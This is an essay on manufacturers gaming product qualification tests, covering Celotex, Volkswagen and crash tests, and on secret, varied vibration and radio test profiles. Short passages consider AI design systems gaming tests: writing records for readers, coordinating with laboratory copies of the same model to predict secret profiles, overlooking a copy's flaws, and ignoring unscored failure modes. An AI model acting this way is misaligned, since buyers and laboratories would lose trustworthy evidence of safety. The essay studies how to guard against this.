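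In June 2014, the NHBC, which insures and inspects new homes, questioned whether Celotex had made the test wall unusually strong by using large 12 mm panels with very small gaps. Celotex planned to answer that only 12 mm panels had been available, which was untrue.

The evidence of intent in this case comes from emails, slides and witnesses. The Inquiry concluded that Celotex had consciously manipulated the design of the rig and deliberately concealed the boards from its customers. Celotex says its own review after the fire uncovered information its management had not known, according to Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*. That is consistent with the Inquiry's findings only if Celotex means different managers from those who saw the slides in 2014.

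The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found a simpler mismatch at Arconic, which made the cladding panels. In 2006, Arconic's British sales representative told senior colleagues that the company had given customers fire certificates for products other than those it was selling. An earlier panel with a different core and coating had passed the tests in 1997, but the laboratory had stated that the results applied only to the specimens tested.

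### How the ways of passing differ

These manufacturers obtained their passes in different ways, and a customer would need a different check to detect each one:

| How the product passes | Example | Would repeating the published test on a product from a shop reveal it? | What would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of what nobody tests | SUVs that were weak on the passenger's side | No | A test of the neglected condition |
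| Tuning to the test | Passenger airbags apparently designed for known crash tests | No | A test under slightly different conditions |
| Recognising the test | Volkswagen's software | No | The same measurement in ordinary use, or a study of the software |
| A specimen unlike the product | Celotex's wall with extra boards | Yes | Checking the specimen against what customers will receive |

Neglect and tuning can both come from ordinary engineering, and tuning can be useful. Mueller thought many of the 2017 midsize cars had passenger airbags designed to do well in the IIHS test and in another test the government was considering. Those airbags help passengers in similar crashes, whatever the designer's motive. The benefit becomes doubtful when real crashes differ from the test in ways that affect how the airbag performs.

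An unrepresentative specimen undermines the result at an earlier point. In the terms used before, F is the set of conditions that trigger a flaw and Q is the set that the tests cover. The laboratory shows that

F(specimen) ∩ Q = ∅,

and the customer assumes that F(product) ∩ Q is empty too. If the two objects differ in a way that matters, the product can fail under the very conditions in the test report. Adding more conditions to Q does not help, because the laboratory would apply them to the wrong object.

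#### Which of these could happen in qualification?

The closest parallel with space equipment is carmakers' neglect of untested conditions, because makers of both work to limits on mass, money and time. A gap in satellite testing would rarely be as obvious as the one in the crash tests, since laboratories shake a satellite box along all three axes. It is more likely to involve stresses that occur together or damage that takes years to develop. Unlike a car buyer, who has to choose from what is on sale, a satellite's builder can also write extra requirements into the contract.

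A qualification model can also be unrepresentative, if it has better parts or is assembled more carefully than the later units. The rules for space equipment give customers more protection than Celotex's customers had, because the supplier must record the unit's configuration and the satellite's builder may attend the test. At Celotex's first fire test, everyone the Inquiry names as present worked for Celotex, its consultants or BRE. But BRE also had rules for checking specimens, and the right to attend a test does little to protect a customer who sends nobody competent to compare the unit with its drawings.

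Software in an electronics box could also recognise a test, but its manufacturer has less incentive to cheat than Volkswagen did. Volkswagen's customers did not notice the extra nitrogen oxides, whereas an airline or satellite operator usually notices when a box stops working. Thompson and colleagues could drive a car on an ordinary road with instruments in the boot, and an aircraft can carry instruments on a test flight, but a satellite box is exposed to its real environment only after launch, so cheating would be harder to detect before then.

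At Volkswagen and Celotex, investigators found evidence of intent in a second calibration, in emails and in slides with a missing line. A company that commissions designs from an AI system would need similar records, such as the alternatives the system rejected and the conditions it chose to simulate. These records would be less helpful if the system wrote them knowing that someone would read them. Roper's email was useful to the Inquiry partly because he wrote it for colleagues.

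### Why these cases do not show how common gaming is

We can't reliably estimate from these cases how often manufacturers exploit a known test, because nobody knows what fraction of such cases is discovered. These three were found in very different ways: IIHS chose to crash seven SUVs on the other side, a small research contract happened to include two Volkswagens, and the evidence about Celotex came out after a fatal fire. Three known cases would suggest about six in total if investigators discover half of them, but about 300 if they discover one in a hundred.

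Some kinds of gaming are probably also easier to detect than others. A weak bracket leaves less evidence than software or emails do, and if it breaks in service, engineers may blame bad luck or an unforeseen load. Deliberate fraud therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all gaming than of the known cases.

The SUV study is the only one of the three that gives something like a rate, because IIHS reported all seven results. Four of the seven SUVs had much weaker structures on the passenger's side. IIHS does not claim to have picked the models at random, and even if it had, four out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 18% and 90%.

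## Can a test be kept secret and still support a certificate?

Carmakers knew which side of the car would hit the IIHS barrier, and Volkswagen's engineers knew the schedule of speeds. Withholding such details could prevent any problems that come from knowing them, but most people who rely on a test result never see the laboratory, and they may learn very little from a certificate if nobody can look up the test. How much of a test can be kept secret while its certificate remains useful depends on who needs to know what, and when.

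### What people need from a certificate

A designer has to know what to build for. A second laboratory may have to repeat the test, and a buyer or a foreign authority has to decide whether to rely on a result it did not witness. A manufacturer whose product fails needs a way to show any mistake the laboratory made.

The FAA's advisory circular on DO-160, AC 21-16G, shows how much of this depends on a public text. It lets a manufacturer ask to use an edition other than the one in the approval standard for its type of equipment. The FAA treats editions D to G as equally safe if the Environmental Qualification Form names the edition, with some exceptions. The fire tests in edition F, for example, are not sufficient for large airliners or engines, and those in edition G are sufficient for large airliners but not for engines. An installer may also use a box that passed the tests in MIL-STD-810G,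 after comparing those tests with DO-160G to show that the box is as safe in its new location.

These judgements require knowing what each test involved. The circular's appendix lists the changes between editions. For example, edition F cut the flow of water in the drip test from 280 to 140 litres per square metre per hour, and edition E dropped a requirement to test equipment cumulatively for temperature, altitude, humidity and vibration. An installer can therefore use the edition named on a form to work out how far an old pass still applies today.

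International trade rules also favour openness. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires governments to publish their technical regulations and the procedures they use to check products against them. They must give applicants their results "in a precise and complete manner", so that applicants can correct faults, and must have a procedure for reviewing complaints. Whenever possible, they should also accept results from other members, even if the procedures differ, once they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. An authority probably could not judge this without knowing something about the foreign procedure.

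The agreement allows governments to carry out reasonable spot checks and to depart from international guides on testing for reasons such as national security and preventing deceptive practices. It does not cover the purchasing specifications that governments write for their own needs. A secret test is therefore easier to defend for a military radio than for a civilian one that its maker wants to sell in many countries.

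#### Rules for the laboratory

Most buyers cannot inspect a laboratory themselves, so they rely on accreditation. Accredited laboratories follow ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), usually called ISO/IEC 17025, which is intended partly to help countries accept each other's results. According to ISHN's *ISO/IEC 17025 competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, accreditation bodies that belong to an international arrangement also submit their own management systems to regular peer review.

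IECEx, which certifies equipment for explosive atmospheres, lists the clauses in its *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018). A laboratory must tell its customer which method it has chosen and get the customer's agreement to any departure from it. They must also agree on the decision rule, which governs how the laboratory allows for measurement uncertainty when it declares a pass or a fail. The laboratory's records must let someone repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Its report must identify the method and state that the results apply only to the items tested.

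These rights belong to the laboratory's customer, who does not have to be the manufacturer. Celotex was BRE's customer, so it could expect to know how BRE would test its wall. If a satellite builder or a public authority hired the laboratory, the laboratory could tell that customer everything and the manufacturer nothing until the test was over. Accreditation bodies would have to accept this reading, which the standard's drafters may not have had in mind. If they did, changing who pays for the test would probably do more for secrecy than rewriting the laboratory rules.

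### Which part of a test could be secret?

A test has four parts, and hiding each of them has a different cost. For the random vibration test on a satellite box, they look like this:

| Part | Example | What people lose if it is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The box must work after vibration up to the expected launch spectrum plus 3 dB | The designer does not know what to build |
| Method | How to fix the box to the shaker, control the motion and measure the response | Other laboratories cannot repeat the test, and outsiders cannot find errors in it |
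| Limits | The most severe test the laboratory may run, and how far a resonance may shift | A buyer cannot tell what a pass means, and a manufacturer cannot tell whether a failure was fair |
| Exact profile | The levels, durations, order and operating modes on the day | Very little, if the laboratory discloses it afterwards |

An honest designer must be told the full requirement, including the margin. Let R be the set of conditions in which the box is required to work, and let p be the profile the laboratory chooses. A sound design works everywhere in R, so it passes whichever p in R the laboratory picks, and keeping that choice secret does not disadvantage the designer. If p lies outside R, a sound design can fail, and the manufacturer has good reason to complain. If the limits of R are published, everyone can check afterwards that p was inside them.

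Real projects are less tidy because few designs are equally strong everywhere in R. A supplier that knows the test profile can save mass by making the design weaker under conditions the profile doesn't cover. Hiding the profile is meant to make the supplier provide the strength the contract requires, but this may be expensive. If R includes combinations of heat and vibration that will hardly ever occur, the buyer may pay to launch metal it does not need. The people who write the requirement would have to think harder about R than they do when a fixed test determines in practice how strong the design must be.

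The test profile has to stay secret for months at most, and the laboratory can print it in its report. For a purely mechanical test, such as one on a bracket, the profile can become public at the design freeze, after which nobody may alter the design submitted for test. For equipment with a processor, the profile should stay secret until the test is over, because someone could still update the software, or the software could recognise a profile it had stored. The laboratory should also record which version of the software it tested.

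### Tests that are secret from outsiders

Governments have run secret tests for decades, though mostly to keep information from enemies rather than from the people who design the equipment.

#### Signals that leak from equipment

Computers and other electronic equipment give off weak radio signals, from which an eavesdropper may be able to reconstruct the information inside. American officials call this problem, and the protection against it, TEMPEST. NIST's glossary entry *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* describes three levels of certified equipment, ranked by how well they contain classified signals. According to the engineering website Test & Measurement Tips, most details of the tests are classified, although the site gives the distances for which they are defined (1, 20 and 100 metres).

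An outsider could use even this small amount of information to estimate the gap between the strictest and loosest limits. In open space, the strength of a radio field is inversely proportional to distance, so it is 100 times weaker at 100 metres than at 1 metre, a difference of 20 log₁₀ 100 = 40 dB. If the three levels correspond to the three distances, the gap might be very roughly 40 dB. This estimate is crude because fields fall faster close to a device, and it doesn't give the value of either limit.

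Manufacturers know much more. The NSA, the American intelligence agency that certifies the products, explained on a page archived in 2013 that a certificate is evidence that the company has demonstrated compliance with the national TEMPEST standard of December 1992. A company could hardly demonstrate compliance without knowing the limits. The limits are kept secret from eavesdroppers, who could use them to work out how close they would have to get.

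Laboratories stay consistent because they share a detailed document and answer to one agency. Cryptome (1999), a website that collects government documents, published a transcription of a released version of the standard. The transcription's headings cover the contents of test plans, the number of measurements, and certification of the instruments, the facility and the background radio noise. The NSA also keeps a list of commercial test facilities.

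The certificate is useful to American agencies and their contractors, who use the NSA's lists to choose products for processing classified information and can trust the agency without reading the limits. The certification process also establishes that the company can keep later units up to standard, which a test of one good unit would not show. A foreign bank that bought the same computer would learn only that it met the NSA's requirements, without knowing what they were.

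#### A secret threat and a public test

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics over a very large area. The American military describes this threat in MIL-STD-2169C, a secret document. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-2169C (NOTICE-1)*, an entry in an online library of military standards, explains how to get the document. Applicants must show that they have a need to know and can store secret information. They then receive it over a secure network or on a compact disc sent by certified mail.

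The tests for protection against the pulse are largely public. The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998) covers fixed command and communications sites, which sit inside a metal shield with a protective device wherever a cable enters. Engineers inject a pulse of current into the cable outside the shield and measure how much gets past the device. A table in the standard gives the shape of the pulse and the largest residue allowed for each class of cable. The companion standard for transportable systems sets minimum performance against the threat in the secret document, according to *MIL-STD-188-125-2*, a page by the equipment supplier ATEC.

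Other public documents take the same approach. A U.S. Army test procedure incorporates the requirements of MIL-STD-2169C and includes photographs of recommended equipment and set-ups. *Overview of MIL-STD-464*, from the training company Tonex, explains that equipment tests in MIL-STD-461G use an unclassified version of E1, the first and fastest part of the pulse, while the cable tests use a slower version. For civilian users, the Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) comes with a report on an injection test of a commercial pressure transmitter.

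Laboratories can therefore repeat these tests without a security clearance, and an outsider can look up which pulse a site's protection withstood. Only people with a clearance can judge how close that pulse comes to the real threat, because the qualification envelope Q is public but part of the service envelope S is secret. Keeping that part secret protects information about weapons, but it does not stop a designer from tailoring equipment to the test.

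Contractors still receive the requirements they have to design for, even when those requirements are secret. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-235-1B*, a handbook on the electromagnetic environments that equipment may meet, has classified parts. Before releasing any of them, a military command must check that the contract needs the data. It must then send only the parts that apply and record every release. The levels in a table in the handbook's first part may be enough for a bid.

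Airport scanners for explosives follow the same pattern. American and European authorities disclose that a scanner must meet a detection standard, but restrict access to the details of which substances and amounts it must detect. Cleared manufacturers receive the information they need to design a scanner, and government-approved centres test it. European governments have agreed on a common evaluation process, so a result from one centre can serve several countries. An airport that buys an approved scanner has to trust the authority about the restricted details.

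### A test that is secret from the developers

NIST, the American standards institute, comes closer to hiding a test from the designer in its evaluations of face recognition software. It publishes a description of the task and of how a developer's program must exchange data with NIST's. Developers submit their finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. It then publishes error rates for different kinds of photograph.

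NIST publishes its test method but not the exact photographs it uses. It runs every program on the same photographs and on its own computers, so the results are easy to compare. NIST does not certify the software, but outsiders can learn a good deal from the published error rates. They do have to trust NIST to describe the photographs fairly.

Hardware is harder to test this way. NIST can run a thousand programs on the same photographs without wearing anything out, and can estimate each program's error rate from millions of comparisons. A satellite supplier's only qualification model may be worn or damaged after one series of tests, and those tests give something closer to a single pass or fail. A customer could keep the vibration profile secret, as NIST does with its photographs, but would learn much less from each test.

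The military precedents and the scanners show that insiders can rely on a certificate even when the public cannot see the test. They are weak evidence that people can still rely on a certificate when the designer cannot see the test, because the designers in those programmes know the requirements they have to meet. NIST's evaluations are better evidence for this, but only for software and for rankings.

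### What the results give away

Even a test that stays locked away becomes better known each time someone takes it. Suppose a manufacturer expects its product to pass with probability q. On average, the result then gives it

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when q is 50%. If the manufacturer is already 90% sure of passing, it learns only 0.47 bits on average.

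The six factors described earlier, with five levels each, allow 15,625 settings. If a secret test used one setting chosen uniformly at random, identifying it would take log₂ 15,625 ≈ 13.9 bits of information. A manufacturer would need at least 14 pass-or-fail results, and 14 would be enough only if it could build each product to fail under half of the remaining settings. If each product had a 90% chance of passing, the manufacturer would need about 30 results. A software developer might manage that many submissions, but a supplier of satellite equipment could afford only two or three.

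A failure report can reveal far more. If it lists the temperature, air pressure, humidity, voltage, vibration and operating mode when the box failed, the manufacturer learns all 13.9 bits at once. But an engineer needs those details to repair the fault, and governments have promised each other that applicants will get precise and complete results. A report containing only the word "fail" would protect the profile, but the supplier would have to guess the cause and might strengthen the wrong part.

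The simplest solution is for the laboratory to use each profile for only one certification attempt. It can then give the supplier a full report and choose a new profile for the next attempt. It can also repeat the profile that the product failed, to check the repair. The supplier will gradually learn what kinds of profile the laboratory tends to choose, but it should already know most of this from the published limits. The drawback is that different products are tested with different profiles, so the laboratory has to ensure that their results remain comparable.

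New profiles create another opening if a manufacturer can keep trying. Suppose a flawed design has a 50% chance of failing on each attempt. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

A buyer who sees only the successful report cannot tell that it came from a third attempt. ISO/IEC 17025 makes this worse by requiring the laboratory to keep the customer's results confidential unless the customer agrees to release them or the law requires it. Celotex's slides similarly left out its failed fire test. A secret test therefore needs a rule that every certificate must list all earlier attempts, including those at other laboratories. If the buyer commissions the tests, it receives the failed results directly.

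### Leaks

A test that many people have to know will probably leak eventually. The NSA was still citing the 1992 TEMPEST standard in 2013, so staff at many companies and laboratories had to keep any limits that had not changed secret for more than twenty years.

A test profile needs much less protection. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the secret, independently of the others. If 200 people keep it for 20 years, the chance of at least one leak is

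1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

If ten people keep the profile secret for two months, the chance of a leak is about 0.17%. The 0.1% figure is invented, and a supplier with a large contract at stake might give someone a reason to leak the profile. But the comparison holds for a wide range of values, because the risk grows with both the number of people and the time. A leaked profile is also easy to replace if the laboratory finds out before the test, while a new national standard can take years. Keeping records of release, as the Department of Defense requires for its handbook, would also help, because a short list of names makes a leak easier to trace.

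### Suppliers who write the procedure

The test profile cannot be secret from a satellite supplier that writes its own test procedure, and the laboratory needs the supplier's knowledge of the equipment being tested.

The supplier could write the parts of the test procedure that depend on the box, including the fixtures, safe handling and the signs that operators should stop. The customer's engineers or the laboratory would then choose the levels, order and operating modes within agreed limits. According to IECEx, a laboratory must revalidate a standard method if it modifies the method or uses it outside its intended scope. Choosing values that the method already allows should not require revalidation, so the extra work need not be large.

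The customer would still need staff who can choose a sensible profile. A small satellite company may have nobody who knows enough about vibration, and may end up asking the supplier. It could hire an independent laboratory, but the laboratory would need to know a good deal about the satellite.

If a manufacturer also objects that it cannot trust a laboratory whose test it has not seen, the laboratory can demonstrate its accuracy without revealing the profile. In the proficiency tests that ISO/IEC defines, several laboratories measure the same or similar items under conditions fixed in advance, and an organiser compares their results. Those conditions can be public, and a laboratory that reproduces a published reference profile accurately can probably reproduce a secret one of the same kind. It can also test samples whose true values its staff do not know.

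### AI systems inside the laboratory

Hiding a profile from a design system does not help much if the laboratory uses AI to write procedures, run the shaker or analyse the data. The same company might provide both systems, or the two might share a document store, so the profile could reach the designer even if no engineer at the supplier has opened the file.

If the laboratory and the supplier use copies of the same model, the supplier's copy may be able to predict which unexpected profile the laboratory's copy will choose by answering the same question itself, without any communication between them. Nobody knows how well this would work for vibration tests, but researchers could easily find out by giving two copies of a model the same limits and counting how often their profiles agree. Choosing the profile with a table of random numbers avoids the problem, because neither copy can predict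 the draw.

The laboratory rules were not written for such systems. The clauses that IECEx reproduces apply the duty of confidentiality to staff, committee members, contractors and others who act for the laboratory. The rules class software as equipment, which has to be accurate and identifiable by version. The laboratory remains responsible for managing the information through legally enforceable commitments, so it could write the necessary limits into its contract with an AI company. It would also have to make sure that the limits work, for instance by keeping the profile on a computer with no connection to the AI system and entering it by hand.

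An AI system that analyses the results creates a different risk, because it could overlook a fault in a design by a copy of itself. Keeping the profile secret does not protect against this, so a person or an unrelated program would have to check the raw measurements.

### Mistakes that nobody outside can see

Public test standards contain errors, and many readers have a chance to find them. The appendix to the FAA's circular records several corrections to DO-160. Edition D corrected the fuel mixture calculation for the explosion test. It also removed fire extinguishants from a list of test liquids, because those on aircraft were normally gases. In the humidity test, edition F changed a temperature to 38 degrees to match the accompanying figure. In the crash safety tests, it corrected a figure that might have led a laboratory to apply the load in the wrong direction.

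The appendix does not record who noticed these errors, but laboratories and manufacturers had used the text for years and had good reason to read it closely. A secret standard has fewer readers, and most of them work for the same government or depend on it for business. An outside audit can help. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors, reported that some in the military believed staff lacked adequate training for TEMPEST evaluations and inspections. The directive that addressed the auditors' concerns did not come out until February 1990.

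This is a strong argument against hiding the method or the limits, but a weaker one against hiding a profile, which is a short list of numbers inside a framework that everyone can read. The profile could still contain errors. If someone typed 20 minutes instead of 2, the supplier could not warn the laboratory before the shaker ruined the supplier's only qualification model. A program that compares the profile with the published limits would catch the mistake if 20 minutes lay outside them, and a second engineer could check for errors within the limits. If the box still breaks, the laboratory has to give the supplier the complete profile, because the supplier cannot otherwise contest the result.

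## Can a vibration or radio test be varied and stay comparable?

If a laboratory draws a new test profile for every attempt, two suppliers' boxes will go through different tests, and the buyer needs some assurance that neither test was easier. Vibration engineers have long worked on this problem, because they often have to replace years on a lorry with hours on a shaker. By 1972 an American monograph series had a whole volume on it, *Equivalence Techniques for Vibration Testing*. The engineers' methods are good at comparing how much fatigue two tests cause, but they cover few other kinds of failure.

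### One spectrum, many motions

Laboratories already vary random vibration every time they run it. The computer that controls the shaker builds the motion by adding up many sine waves:

x(t) = Σ √(2 S(f_k) Δf) cos(2πf_k t + φ_k)

Here S(f_k) is the PSD's value at frequency f_k, and Δf is the spacing between frequencies. The PSD determines the size of each wave but not its phase φ_k, the point in its cycle at which the wave starts. The computer draws the phases at random, so nobody knows beforehand when the hardest jolt will come.

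Shock tests leave even more freedom. A shock response spectrum records only the highest response of each imaginary oscillator. For an oscillator without damping, the highest acceleration after the shock has ended is

2πf |A(f)|,

where f is the oscillator's natural frequency and |A(f)| measures how much motion at that frequency the shock contains. The phases do not appear in the formula, so the same shock played backwards gives the same value. With damping, the match is only approximate, but laboratories can still use this freedom when a shaker imitates an explosive charge with a longer, smoother pulse.

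A longer pulse can also make a part swing back and forth more times. The shock response spectrum shows the size of the largest swing but not the number of swings, so engineers need another measure for damage that builds up.

### Trading time for intensity

Metal can break under a load it would easily carry once, if the load returns often enough. This is fatigue, and engineers usually add it up with Miner's rule, also called the Palmgren–Miner rule. *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019) traces the rule to Palmgren's work on ball bearings in 1924 and finds that it is still by far the most used in fatigue design, despite many more elaborate proposals. If a part can survive N_j cycles at stress s_j, each of those cycles uses up 1/N_j of its life. After n_j cycles at each stress, the total damage is

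D = Σ n_j / N_j,

and the part fails when D reaches 1.

For many metals, the number of cycles to failure falls as a power of the stress, N = C/s^b, where C and b are constants of the material. At a fixed frequency the number of cycles is proportional to the time t, so the damage is proportional to t s^b. Two tests therefore do equal damage if

t₁ s₁^b = t₂ s₂^b.

The 3 dB margin of a qualification run raises the stress by a factor of √2, or 1.41. With b = 8, damage builds up (√2)⁸ = 16 times as fast, so 2 minutes at the test level do as much damage as 32 minutes at the expected level.

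MIL-STD-810H uses the same relationship to shorten tests:

t_test = t_service × (g_service / g_test)^m

Here g is the g_rms of the vibration, and m replaces b. The standard gives 7.5 as the traditional value of m for random vibration, describes values from 5 to 8 as common, and gives 6 for sinusoidal vibration. The same 2 minutes at +3 dB are equivalent to 27 minutes at the expected level if m is 7.5, but only 11 minutes if m is 5.

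With b = 8, doubling the vibration amplitude would cause failure in 1/256 of the time. Vibration Research's *How do I Measure the Life of my Product?* warns against assuming it would take half the time. According to Li and Susmel, who study accelerated fatigue tests, most industrial users follow established standards, such as ISO 16750-3 for electronics in road vehicles, IEC 61373 for railway equipment and MIL-STD-810G.

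A laboratory could use the relationship to vary a test and keep the damage constant. It could run the box 1 dB below the nominal test level for 5 minutes instead of 2, for example, which is an even trade if b is 8. The true exponent may be different, and the error grows quickly with the size of the change:

| Replacement for 2 minutes at +3 dB | Damage if b is really 4 | If b is 8 | If b is really 12 |
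|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes at +2 dB | 158% | 100% | 63% |
| 32 minutes at the expected level | 400% | 100% | 25% |

Changes of about 1 dB are therefore fairly safe even when engineers know little about the material. They are also no larger than the deviations ECSS allows in a single run.

Equal damage is useful for comparing products because it can mean an equal chance of failure. Apparently identical brackets rarely break after the same number of cycles, so engineers draw fatigue curves for a chosen probability of failure. *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (2023) models the life of a part as a random variable and shows that Miner's rule then gives a quantile of that life. If the model is right and engineers use the curve for a 5% chance of failure, 5% of the parts will have failed by the end of a profile that brings the damage to exactly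 1. Any other profile that brings the damage to 1 on the same curve gives the parts the same chance of failure, so the two tests are equally hard.

Because the phases are random, this equality is only approximate. For a lightly damped resonance and b = 8, the standard deviation of the damage between runs, as a share of its average, is roughly √(6.3/(ζN)), where N is the number of cycles and ζ is the damping ratio, which equals 1/(2Q) for a quality factor Q. The circuit board in the earlier example has Q = 25, so ζ is 0.02. If its resonance is at 100 Hz, it goes through 12,000 cycles in two minutes, and the damage varies by about 16% between runs. The damage to two suppliers' boxes can therefore differ by about this much even when both go through the same test.

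### Matching whole profiles

An electronics box has hundreds of parts with different natural frequencies, and a new profile may be harder on some and easier on others. Engineers therefore calculate the damage for a whole row of oscillators, as they do for shock, and plot it against natural frequency. The result is the fatigue damage spectrum. For steady random vibration it is approximately

FDS(f) = (K^b / C) × f T × [Q S(f) / (2(2πf)³)]^(b/2) × Γ(1 + b/2).

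T is the duration, and f T is the number of cycles. The term in square brackets is twice the oscillator's mean square displacement relative to the shaker, and K converts displacement into stress. The gamma function Γ accounts for the mixture of large and small swings in random motion.

To compare two random profiles, engineers don't need most of these values. K, C, Q and Γ are the same for both and cancel out, which leaves one condition at each frequency:

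T₁ S₁(f)^(b/2) = T₂ S₂(f)^(b/2)

If both profiles have the same duration and a constant spectrum, this forces them to be identical. A laboratory gets more freedom if it divides the run into parts, because only the sum of the damage has to match. Suppose the nominal test is 2 minutes of a flat spectrum and b is 8. The laboratory could instead run 1 minute with the lower half of the frequencies at 1.18 times the nominal PSD and the upper half at 0.5 times, then swap the halves for another minute. Since

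1.18⁴ + 0.5⁴ ≈ 2,

each oscillator suffers the same damage as before, apart from those near the boundary between the halves. In decibels, the changes are +0.7 and −3. If the true exponent is 4, the divided run does about 82% of the intended damage, and if it is 12, about 136%.

The match depends on several assumptions, and each can fail in ordinary hardware:

- The response is linear, so twice the input produces twice the stress. Bolted joints often slip under strong vibration, which changes both their stiffness and their damping.
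- One exponent fits every part. For welded steel, Eurocode 3, a European building standard, uses an exponent of 3 over much of the stress range, while smooth aluminium can have one of about 9. A box contains solder, plastic and ceramics too.
- One value of Q fits every part. This hardly matters between two random profiles, because Q cancels, but it matters greatly between random vibration and a slow sine sweep. The damage from the sweep relative to the random run is proportional to Q^(b/2 − 1). If b is 8 and Q is 50 instead of 25, the sweep does eight times as much damage relative to the random run as engineers expected.
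- The vibration is steady and Gaussian, which means that its acceleration follows the bell curve. Vibration Research illustrates how a signal without this property can have the same PSD as one with it. Suppose a signal spends a tenth of its time at twice the average g_rms and is weaker for the rest, so that its overall PSD does not change. With b = 8, it does about 26 times as much damage as a steady signal.
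- The order of the loads makes no difference. *Probabilistic characterization of the effect of transient stochastic loads* (2020) points out that the usual way of counting cycles completely ignores their order in time. A large early load may start a crack that smaller loads then extend. Miner's rule gives the same total whichever comes first, so it cannot confirm that two orders are equally severe.

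Small cycles are another source of error. Engineers often leave them out to shorten a test, according to the study of Gaßner curves, although some design handbooks treat them as damaging, especially in welded joints. A profile that replaces many small cycles with a few large ones may therefore do less damage to a weld than calculated.

The most direct way to check that two profiles match is to divide identical units into two groups, run each group under one of the profiles until every unit fails, and compare how long they lasted. If the lives of identical units scatter by a factor of about 1.6, nine units in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in life. Destroying 18 units is cheap for brackets or circuit boards but far too expensive for most satellite equipment.

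### Finding flaws that the model leaves out

Suppose two circuit boards in a box sit so close together that they touch when one of them swings by 3σ, where σ is its rms swing in the random vibration test. The swinging board resonates at 100 Hz.

The laboratory could replace the random run with a steady 100 Hz sine wave for the same 2 minutes. With b = 8, a sine that makes the board swing by 2.1σ in every cycle does the same fatigue damage. The boards then never touch, and the box passes. In the random run, about 1.1% of the swings exceed 3σ, so the boards touch roughly 130 times and may short-circuit. The random run can therefore reveal a flaw that the sine test misses, even though the fatigue damage is almost the same. A screw that loosens only under many regular swings in a row might do so only in the sine test.

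An AI system that scores its own designs with the fatigue damage spectrum would treat all the profiles in a matched family as equally hard, so it would gain nothing from knowing which one the laboratory had picked. It would also have no reason to leave a gap between the boards, because a collision between them does not affect the score. Varying the test within the family gives the laboratory some chance to discover such omissions. Someone who hides a flaw deliberately could choose one that no profile in the family triggers, and to find it the laboratory would have to vary the test more than the family allows.

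The difference between the profiles also makes a failure harder to judge. A supplier whose boards touched in the random run can point out that a competitor's box, tested with the sine run, might have failed the random run too. The fatigue calculation can't show whether it would have, because it does not cover collisions. The failure is still fair if the profile was within the contract's requirement, even if the competitor was lucky to get the sine run. A buyer who wants to rank the two boxes by strength still needs damage equivalence between the profiles.

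Engineers can also examine the broken part. A fatigue crack usually leaves fine marks on the metal that are visible under a microscope. If they find these marks, they can recalculate the damage with a realistic exponent to see whether the varied profile was harsher than intended. If they find dents where two boards hit each other, the exponent doesn't matter, and they need to know how far the requirement allowed the boards to swing.

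### One direction or three

A vibration test can also vary in direction. Rizzo and Blackburn (2017), in *The history of a decision*, trace the usual practice of shaking one axis at a time to a choice made for MIL-STD-810 in the 1960s. Shakers that move in several directions at once have since become practical.

A calculation in Vibrationdata's *Single vs. Multi-axial Vibration Testing* shows how different the two approaches can be. It concerns a fillet, a rounded inner corner where stress concentrates. In service, vibration along all three axes adds to the stress in this corner, while each run on an ordinary shaker reproduces only one contribution. With b = 6.4, the corner suffers 8.8 times as much damage in service as in the three separate runs. To make up for a damage ratio R, the laboratory has to raise each run by

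(20/b) log₁₀ R = (20/6.4) × log₁₀ 8.8 ≈ 2.95 dB.

A more detailed calculation gives a ratio of 7.5, which corresponds to 2.7 dB. Either way, making up for shaking one axis at a time would take up most of a 3 dB qualification margin. However, according to Vibrationdata, engineers often build a single test spectrum from the highest value on any axis at each frequency, which makes most runs harsher than service along the axis being shaken.

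No single correction makes single-axis and multi-axis tests match at every point on the box. If the three axes contribute equally to the stress at a point, the ratio is 3^(b/2 − 1), or about 11 for b = 6.4. If only one axis contributes, the ratio is 1, and a laboratory that added 2.95 dB would give that point 8.8 times its service damage.

In *Responses of structures to SDOF vs MDOF vibration testing* (2016), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories compared shaking a plate in a single direction (SDOF) with shaking it in several at once (MDOF). They used different vibration strengths and ran the single-axis tests on both an ordinary shaker and a multi-axis one, which reduces the risk of mistaking a difference between the machines for an effect of direction. They compared the control levels, the energy of the response, the plate's resonant behaviour and its peak accelerations, and found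 differences between single-axis and multi-axis shaking. They also note that shaking in several directions at once can change the stresses and the rate at which damage builds up. But the tests measured the plate's response, and a plate that responds differently will not necessarily break sooner.

A customer who varies its tests should keep the number of axes the same for every supplier, or treat a multi-axis run as an additional test with its own limits. The multi-axis run is probably better for finding flaws that depend on direction, but its results cannot be converted into single-axis results without a detailed model of the box, which would usually come from the supplier.

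### Radio tests in a stirred room

A reverberation chamber deliberately varies the conditions of a radio test and still gives comparable results. In an ordinary susceptibility test, a technician points an antenna at the box from a few chosen sides, in a room whose walls absorb radio waves. A reverberation chamber has bare metal walls that reflect the waves, so they cross the room in all directions and form a pattern of strong and weak spots. A large metal paddle, called a stirrer, changes the pattern each time it turns to a new position. DO-160G and MIL-STD-461 both allow such chambers for some radiated tests.

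Nobody can predict how strong the field will be at a particular point for a particular stirrer position. Its statistics, however, are simple. If engineers measure the field along one direction at a point, the probability that its power exceeds x times the average is

P = e^(−x).

The average is nearly the same throughout the working part of the room, and engineers set it by adjusting the transmitter. They can therefore calculate how strong the strongest exposure is likely to be after n independent stirrer positions. On average, it is

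1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

times the mean power. For different numbers of positions, this gives the following values, in decibels above the mean power:

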